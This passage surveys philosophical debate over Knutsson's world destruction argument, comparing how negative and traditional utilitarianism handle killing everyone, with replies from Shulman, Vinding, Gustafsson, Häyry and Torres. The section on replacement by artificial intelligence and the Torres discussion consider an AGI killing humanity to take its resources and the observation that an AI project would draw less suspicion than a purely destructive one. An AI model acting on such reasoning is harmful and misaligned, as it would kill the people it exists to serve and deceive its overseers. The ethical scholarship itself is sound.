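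Many people say they have had positive experiences. Knutsson allows that they may be misremembering or observing themselves badly, but he does not rely on this. He thinks people can choose how to label an experience, and that the disagreement seems to come down to fundamental judgements. Beyond that, he is "unsure what more can be said."

A traditional utilitarian has little reason to accept any of this. The two theories differ on whether happiness counts, and someone who values happiness is unlikely to stop because another person finds none in his own experience. Tännsjö holds that happiness is something people feel and that they can hardly be wrong about how happy they are at the moment. If the dispute is only about labels, a person who calls joy positive isn't making a mistake either.

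Denying that positive well-being exists would also make traditional and negative utilitarianism always agree about what to do. P(a) would be zero for every act, so maximizing P(a) − N(a) would mean minimizing N(a). Suboptimal Paradise could never occur, since nobody could have more well-being than people who do not suffer. The denial therefore cannot show that traditional utilitarianism has worse implications than negative utilitarianism. Without it, Knutsson's verdict that traditional utilitarianism's implications are more objectionable depends mainly on the lesser-evil reply.

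### Would killing everyone ever be the best act?

Utilitarians often answer the smaller counterexamples by saying that such killings would almost never have the best results in real life. Knutsson asks whether anyone will ever be in a situation where killing everyone is both possible and the best available act. He thinks such a situation is about as likely under negative utilitarianism, where no one would be replaced, as under traditional utilitarianism, where those killed would be replaced. He gives no probabilities and does not claim to settle the matter, but he argues that there are many considerations on both sides, so a critic who thinks the situation is more likely under negative utilitarianism needs to explain why.

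Some considerations apply to both theories. People who compromise with others are more likely to achieve at least their most important goals, and hardly anyone would agree to a plan to kill everyone.

Knutsson also presents a less familiar argument, based on work by Caspar Oesterheld. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who resemble the person deciding. That person's choice is evidence about how those agents behave. Someone who decides to kill everyone should therefore think it more likely that similar agents elsewhere also do things he or she would disapprove of.

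Suppose the killing would improve the world by 1,000 units according to the agent's own values. Suppose also that choosing it raises the estimated probability of committing a harmful act by one in a million for each of 10 billion similar agents, and that each such act would make the world worse by 1 unit. The expected loss is 10,000 units, so the killing is not worthwhile. This reasoning requires a decision theory that counts what a choice indicates as well as what it causes. Knutsson sees no reason why the reasoning would help one form of utilitarianism more than the other.

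Negative utilitarians have further reasons to doubt that killing everyone would reduce suffering, and Knutsson takes many of them from the writer Brian Tomasik. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so their suffering would count against the killing even if nature contains more enjoyment than suffering. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again, and a new civilisation might eventually spread through space. If humans survived, they might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle places where aliens would otherwise cause more suffering than humans would.

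But humans might also spread suffering beyond Earth, which their extinction would prevent. A new civilisation might not have time to evolve before Earth became uninhabitable. Knutsson also considers whether humans might one day create new universes or reduce the number that arise naturally. These possibilities make it uncertain what negative utilitarianism would recommend, but that uncertainty will not reassure someone who objects to letting everyone's survival depend on such a calculation.

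### Replacement by artificial intelligence

Knutsson doubts the common assumption that killing everyone is more feasible than killing and replacing everyone. He thinks that anyone who tried to kill everyone without replacement would face great obstacles. In contrast, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level intelligence in a wide range of areas, might both cause human extinction and create many more sentient beings. It might expand beyond Earth to get resources for its goals, creating these beings in the process.

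That possibility gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to use AGI to kill everyone, because suffering could increase enormously. A traditional utilitarian might welcome the new beings if they were happy enough. Knutsson suggests that an AGI with roughly traditional utilitarian values might kill humans because it needed their resources, because they were in its way, or because it was focused on much larger stakes in space. He adds that an AI project would arouse less suspicion than a purely destructive one, since it would also promise benefits.

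However, an attempt to replace humanity in this way could fail and prevent vast happiness or create vast suffering. Knutsson therefore finds it plausible that traditional utilitarians should prefer a careful, peaceful approach to AGI. An agent who was confident enough about how an AGI would behave might still reach a different conclusion on either theory. Knutsson leaves that comparison to a more detailed analysis of AI scenarios.

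Later writers have discussed replacement by AI. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers future AI systems that could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Total utilitarianism would give them all the resources, and Hong argues that, given consequentialism, so would every existing theory that values only well-being. The polemical commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs, though it grants that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. These works make Suboptimal Earth look less like a mere thought experiment, but they do not show that killing everyone would ever be the best way to create such beings, since traditional utilitarians might be able to create them peacefully.

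### Following rules instead of calculating

The last reply appeals to indirect act-utilitarianism, which the philosopher R. M. Hare used to defend utilitarianism. On this view, an act is right if it has the best results, but people usually get better results by not trying to calculate them. They should instead adopt moral rules and develop good character traits, including dispositions that would stop them from killing everyone.

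Knutsson gives three reasons why this does not answer the objection. First, indirect act-utilitarianism keeps the same criterion of rightness, so killing everyone could still be right even if a person with the best character would refuse to do it. Second, the best dispositions vary from person to person, and it might be best for at least one president, dictator or corporate leader to be prepared to kill everyone in exceptional circumstances. Third, if the theory allows people to calculate on some occasions, a choice with stakes this high is an obvious occasion for it.

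The point about the criterion is enough on its own, because the objection concerns what makes an act right. The other two points are more disputable. An indirect utilitarian could answer that powerful people making momentous choices can do the most damage if they miscalculate, so they especially need a firm rule against killing.

In any case, a negative utilitarian could say the same. Knutsson gives the example of someone whose willingness to kill everyone shows in subtle ways, so other people sense that something is wrong. This would make it harder for that person to achieve good results, whether they aimed to reduce suffering or increase net well-being.

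### Whether intuitions about the cases are reliable

In the deleted appendix, Knutsson also asks whether people can trust their intuitions about these cases. Tännsjö explains the intuition about the organ case as an evolved reluctance to kill with physical force. That explanation does not easily apply to killing everyone, since the act still seems wicked even though R. N. Smart's ruler does not have to touch anyone.

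The intuitions don't depend on huge numbers either, since the verdicts of traditional and negative utilitarianism still seem terrible in a small case. Suppose ten people on an isolated island will each have 50 units of positive and 20 units of negative well-being. Someone could painlessly kill them, and could also create ten replacements with 60 and 20 units each. Traditional utilitarianism requires killing and replacing them, because this raises the net total from 300 to 400. Negative utilitarianism requires killing them without replacement, because this reduces suffering from 200 to zero.

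Someone might instead blame the intuitions on the wish to survive, which Tännsjö thinks evolution has given people. But that wish would make people recoil from their own deaths whether or not happier beings would replace them.

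## Responses to the paper, 2019 to 2026

In September 2019, shortly after the paper appeared online, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised its Suboptimal Earth scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked people who identify as utilitarians whether they accept that it would be right to kill and replace everyone, and how opinion divides among utilitarian philosophers.

Nobody in the discussion had figures on how many philosophers would accept replacement. One participant cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, but could only guess how many of those would. Knutsson joined the discussion and named a few living traditional utilitarians, including Tännsjö and Peter Singer, but could think of none who had discussed killing and replacing everyone. He also warned that it might be hard to find out what they think, because a utilitarian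 who accepts the conclusion might expect better results from denying it.

### Cooperation with people who have other values

The researcher Carl Shulman, who is sympathetic to consequentialism but not a utilitarian, rejected the conclusion. His main reason was contractarian. Contractarians think moral rules are those that people with different aims could agree on, and hardly anyone would agree to die so that happier strangers could exist. Shulman also gave weight to common sense and to having more than one moral outlook. He found the killing especially absurd because future beings would have to give up so little to spare people. If they could settle billions of galaxies, leaving one to humanity would mean giving up less than a billionth of the total.

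Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, pointed out that a pure traditional utilitarian cannot appeal to contractarian objections. Such a utilitarian also cannot defend sparing humanity on the grounds that little well-being would be lost, because the traditional criterion makes it wrong to spare humanity if doing so loses even a billionth of the total.

Shulman also offered utilitarians a practical argument that they gain more by trading with people who have other values than by fighting them, and so should commit in advance to not harming others. Knutsson responded by imagining a totalitarian leader who dominates everyone else on Earth and could kill and replace everyone except a few like-minded allies. He asked whether cooperation would still be the best policy for this leader, and whether people can really bind themselves to such a commitment.

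Shulman thought that even this leader would have reasons for restraint. The leader might be living in a computer simulation designed to see how he or she treats others, or might one day meet aliens. The decision might also be evidence of what dictators on other planets do. But Shulman conceded that one can assume all this away, and that the leader would then commit atrocities. He saw this as a reason for everyone else to keep such people from gaining power. Knutsson answered that these reasons for restraint are speculative, and that a new discovery about the universe could overturn them. He thought one could object to a theory that makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on such things.

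Knutsson also pointed out that the traditional criterion applies to everyone, whether or not they are utilitarians. One can ask whether it would be right for a dictator to kill everyone out of hatred, even if the dictator has never heard of consequentialism. Advice to utilitarians about making commitments does not answer that question.

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a case without the conflict between values, in which nearly all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe, and someone then invents a way to replace them with happier beings. Under utilitarianism, it would be right for them to replace themselves voluntarily. One participant found this much less repugnant, since these people would be acting on their own beliefs and need not harm anyone else. This suggests that much of the horror of Suboptimal Earth, and probably of Elimination, comes from killing people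 against their will.

### Accepting replacement

Several participants accepted the conclusion. One distrusted intuitions about particular cases, because evolution would have given people many of these intuitions whether or not they were true. The participant's examples were incest taboos and the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it does no good. This participant preferred to start from two general claims, that only experience matters and that personal identity does not. On this view, it is hard to say what would be bad about vaporising a sleeping person if a perfect copy appeared a millisecond later.

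A negative utilitarian can accept both claims and distrust the intuition against Elimination for the same reason. To favour traditional utilitarianism, the participant also needs the premise that happiness is good in itself, a belief the participant thought evolution could not explain away. But if that premise is true, strong negative utilitarianism is false, and refuting it does not require a case about killing.

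Another participant explained how doubts about personal identity can support replacement. If the person who wakes up tomorrow is not the one who falls asleep tonight, tonight's person will cease to exist whatever anyone does. Killing the sleeper and creating someone happier would then only change which new person exists tomorrow, and it seems better to choose the happier one.

The same participant noted that utilitarians who think people do persist can avoid replacement by adding up lives differently. One option is critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only to the extent that its well-being exceeds a fixed level. Suppose someone has 40 units of well-being left and a replacement would have 50. Traditional utilitarianism favours the replacement. If the critical level is 20, the replacement counts for only 30, so the killing is wrong. But this only raises the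 amount of well-being a replacement needs, since one with 70 units would count for 50 and make the killing right again.

### Which answers address the comparison?

One participant called Suboptimal Earth a strawman, arguing that a utilitarian could agree that the new world would be better and still deny that anyone should kill to bring it about, because the attempt might fail. The participant also objected that the case leaves out a better option, creating the new beings and keeping the existing ones. These are sensible points about real decisions, but the case stipulates that the killing would have the best results. Similarly, R. N. Smart's ruler has a weapon that is certain to work and no peaceful way to end suffering.

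Vinding reminded the other participants that Knutsson's claim was only comparative. People who dismiss Suboptimal Earth as uncooperative, overconfident, incomplete or a strawman therefore have to explain why a negative utilitarian cannot dismiss Elimination on the same grounds. Most people who answered Ngo did not attempt this, understandably, since he had asked only about replacement.

Shulman thought that people have even more reason to keep negative utilitarians from gaining power. On their theory, no part of any life is good in itself, even if the person living it values that part, so their aims are further from everyone else's. Knutsson disagreed but thought that a longer discussion belonged in a separate thread.

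Shulman is right that there is a difference, since a traditional utilitarian ruler would count people's happiness in favour of sparing them. But if happier replacements were available, this ruler would also kill the existing people, however much they valued their lives. Shulman's argument is also about which rulers other people should fear. Someone could agree with him about that and still find the two criteria of rightness equally objectionable.

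### Gustafsson's search for an objection without a counterpart

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, a draft posted on his website on 6 June, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) grants that many well-known counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that affect traditional utilitarianism. He concludes that these counterexamples have little force when one compares the theories, and he looks for a different argument. His abstract does not mention Knutsson, but Vinding (2022) cited Knutsson's paper in connection with this concession when he replied a day later in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*.

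Gustafsson's main case is Bliss versus Torture. The same people exist in both outcomes and live equally long:

- A: Everyone gets a century of pure bliss and then a pinprick.
- B: One person gets a century of torture, and everyone else gets a century without pleasure or pain.

If the population is large enough, negative utilitarianism implies that one ought to choose B. For example, if a century of torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks, then with two billion people, A contains twice as much suffering as B. Traditional utilitarianism favours A whatever the population size, because each person's bliss far outweighs the pinprick.

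The people and their lifespans are fixed, so nobody dies early or is replaced in either outcome, and the replacement argument does not apply. Letting happiness break ties deals with Ord's muzak example but not with this case, because the two outcomes contain different amounts of suffering. B is also hard to defend by insisting that suffering matters more than happiness, since B is the outcome with the torture. Gustafsson adds that A is more equal, that the worst off do better in it, and that everyone would strongly prefer it.

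### Vinding's counterparts

Vinding argues that traditional utilitarianism faces cases of the same kind. In them, a "micro pleasure" is exactly as intense as a "micro pain", so a traditional utilitarian would say that they cancel out. The people and lifespans are again fixed. In Torture for Micro Pleasures, the options are:

- A1: Everyone gets a century without pleasure or pain and then one micro pain.
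- B1: One person gets a century of torture. Everyone else gets 50 years of micro pains, 50 years of micro pleasures and then two more micro pleasures.

If a century of torture is as bad as a billion micro pains, traditional utilitarianism favours B1 once there are more than about 333 million people. Each additional person makes B1 three units better relative to A1, because that person gains two micro pleasures and avoids one micro pain. Negative utilitarianism favours A1, which contains far less suffering.

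According to Vinding, Gustafsson discusses essentially this case in a footnote. Gustafsson replies that anyone who prefers A1 may be imagining the micro pleasures as too weak. If they match the micro pains, B1 should be in most people's interest, or at least A1 should not be overwhelmingly in their interest. Vinding objects that this assumes what traditional utilitarians need to show, that pleasure can make up for pain. A negative utilitarian could equally say that anyone who thinks a micro pain can be outweighed is not imagining a real one. Vinding also objects that Gustafsson ignores the worst feature of B1, that one person is tortured for a century so that others can have tiny pleasures.

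Vinding considers another case, Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures, even more serious:

- A2: Everyone gets a century without pleasure or pain.
- B2: One person gets a century of torture. Everyone else gets 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and then one micro pleasure.

On the same assumption about torture, traditional utilitarianism favours B2 if there are a little over a billion people. Vinding thinks that most people would much rather live in A2. He cites Brian Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, in which about 45 per cent would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The survey is small and asked about a minute rather than 50 years, but the longer period should make people more reluctant.

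Gustafsson could answer that A is better than B for every person, whereas B1 and B2 are better for nearly everyone. But that depends on how we measure what is good for people. When the same people exist in both outcomes, an outcome in which everyone has less net well-being can never be better under traditional utilitarianism, because the total is lower too. Likewise, an outcome in which everyone suffers more can never be better under negative utilitarianism. If only suffering counts, everyone in B except the person tortured is better off than in A, because they avoid the pinprick. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would agree.

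Few other people would, since a century of bliss for a pinprick is a very attractive offer, and this gives Gustafsson's case an advantage over B1. The advantage over B2 is smaller, since hardly anyone would volunteer for 50 years of torture. Vinding allows that the majority for A over B may still be larger than the majority for A2 over B2, but he sees no reason to give the size of a majority more weight than the amount of torture. He has shown that traditional utilitarianism also permits torture for trivial gains when nobody is killed or replaced, but this does not make B easier to accept.

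Gustafsson's footnote also answers an earlier example from Vinding, in which people have no pleasure but have many other goods, such as knowledge and friendship. Under the hedonistic form of traditional utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, a few micro pleasures would justify the loss of all these goods and the torture of one person. Gustafsson replies that the case is a reason to count such goods as part of well-being, not to become a negative utilitarian. Vinding answers that one could instead treat the lack of them as bad, which would lead to a broader negative theory. He admits that this example is much weaker than his others.

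### The dispute over lexical views

Bliss versus Torture is not a problem for every negative view. A lexical view that ranks torture as worse than any number of pinpricks implies that A is better than B. Vinding thinks that the case is persuasive mainly because it involves choosing torture to prevent many tiny pains, which traditional utilitarianism can also require. If the century of bliss in A is replaced with a neutral century, still followed by a minor pain for everyone, negative and traditional utilitarianism both favour the torture when the population is large enough. Vinding concludes that traditional utilitarianism gets Gustafsson's original case right only by accident.

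Gustafsson has a separate case against lexical views:

- C: Everyone gets a century of pure bliss, and one person then gets the briefest and mildest pain that still counts as severe.
- D: Everyone gets a century of pain that is just short of severe.

A view that gives absolute priority to severe pain favours D, however many people there are. Vinding replies that someone who believes in a sharp threshold could place it between discomfort and pain, so that D contains only a century of discomfort. He adds that nearly every theory has some sharp threshold, since a traditional utilitarian thinks that one barely noticeable pain is worse than any number of neutral states. This comparison is not very convincing, because neutral states, unlike a century of discomfort, contain nothing bad to add up.

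Vinding also replies that a lexical view need not have a sharp threshold. Extreme suffering could be worse than any amount of mild suffering without an exact point where the priority begins. Defenders of this view have to answer the familiar argument that, if a large enough amount of slightly milder pain is always worse, one can go step by step from torture to discomfort and conclude that enough discomfort is worse than torture. Vinding refers to work by Knutsson that resists such arguments using many-valued logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A lexical view that withstands these arguments still faces the world destruction argument, as Hedenius found in 1955.

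### Häyry's revision and Torres's classification

In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), the philosopher Matti Häyry changes negative utilitarianism so that it would not require anyone to end all sentient life. He accepts that if only suffering counts, someone who could make humanity vanish by pressing a "Big Red Button" would have a duty to press it. He adds a second basic need, to live according to one's own will, and treats its frustration as just as bad as suffering. He also adds a rule that if reducing one being's frustrated needs would increase another's, the theory gives no final verdict and leaves the decision to a fuller ethical analysis.

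In this version, nobody has a duty to press the button, because humanity can accept the suffering that comes with continued existence. People who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. Häyry extends some of this protection to other animals, since their survival instincts may amount to a will to live.

His treatment of future people is less settled. When he discusses extinction, he treats humanity as a single agent that can accept its own suffering, but when he discusses having children, he counts them as separate individuals who have not accepted anything. He concludes that people have a strong initial duty not to create them. If future people are also separate individuals in the extinction case, the button creates a conflict of needs that the theory does not resolve.

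Häyry responds to the old objection rather than to Knutsson's comparison. He compares his theory with a negative utilitarianism that counts only suffering and with what he takes to be liberal public opinion. He also admits that his rule for conflicts is a kind of constraint that utilitarians do not usually accept. A traditional utilitarian could avoid Suboptimal Earth by adopting a similar constraint, so the revision does not favour either side.

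Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks whether it would be bad if an AI far more capable than humans killed everyone. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early. On "further-loss views", the absence of future people, happiness or culture is also bad. "Pro-extinctionists" think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most consider it wrong to kill people to bring extinction about.

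Torres also shows that the way "humanity" is defined can obscure replacement. Some philosophers use the word to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even machines. If an AI of this kind killed more than eight billion people and took their place, "human extinction" would not have occurred under this definition. Suboptimal Earth with sentient machines could therefore count as the survival of humanity.

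Torres classes Knutsson as a pro-extinctionist, citing a 2023 essay on Knutsson's moral view rather than "The World Destruction Argument". In the passages Torres quotes, Knutsson calls an empty world "the best possible world" but would not call it good. Someone who holds this view can still think it wrong to kill everyone, but only if they reject the idea that an act is right whenever it has the best results.

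### Knutsson's later writings

Knutsson does not base his own moral view on negative utilitarianism. In *My moral view* (2023), the essay that Torres cites, he deliberately avoids choosing an overarching theory. He thinks that people should focus on reducing severe suffering and behave well, and that these basics settle much of what to do in real life. In a 2024 introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding present negative utilitarianism as one of many views that prioritize reducing suffering. Other such views also count injustice as bad or give positive well-being some weight.

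In an unfinished paper, *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, Knutsson (2022) asks what people may do if they think human extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He sets aside killing everyone, forced sterilisation and sabotage, and considers only ordinary acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence. Knutsson argues that if such an act is permissible for other people, it is also permissible for someone with this view of extinction, unless there is a special reason against it. He considers charges of extremism, secrecy and disregard for democracy, and finds none of them convincing against people who act openly and by normal means. The paper covers only extinction without replacement.

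In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) draws on the ethics of risk instead of a general theory such as utilitarianism. He thinks it especially objectionable to expose people to great harm without their consent in order to give someone else a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad. In his example, it may be acceptable to put pedestrians at slightly higher risk by driving fast to get an injured person to hospital if this saves the patient from chronic pain, but not if it only makes someone's pleasure more intense.

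This develops his earlier paper's distinction between killing to prevent harm and killing to create happier beings, whose happiness would be a pure benefit. But the victims don't consent in either Elimination or Suboptimal Earth, so his emphasis on consent counts against both killings. Neither form of utilitarianism gives consent any weight of its own.

Knutsson does not consider the absence of future happiness a disaster, just as he would not call a lifeless planet a disaster. He thinks that people who want to prevent extinction should generally choose measures, such as avoiding great wars, that do not increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering. If everyone died against their will, he would judge it much as he would any other mass death. He would consider ten billion deaths worse than ten million because more people would die, but he would not treat extinction as a separate moral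 concern.
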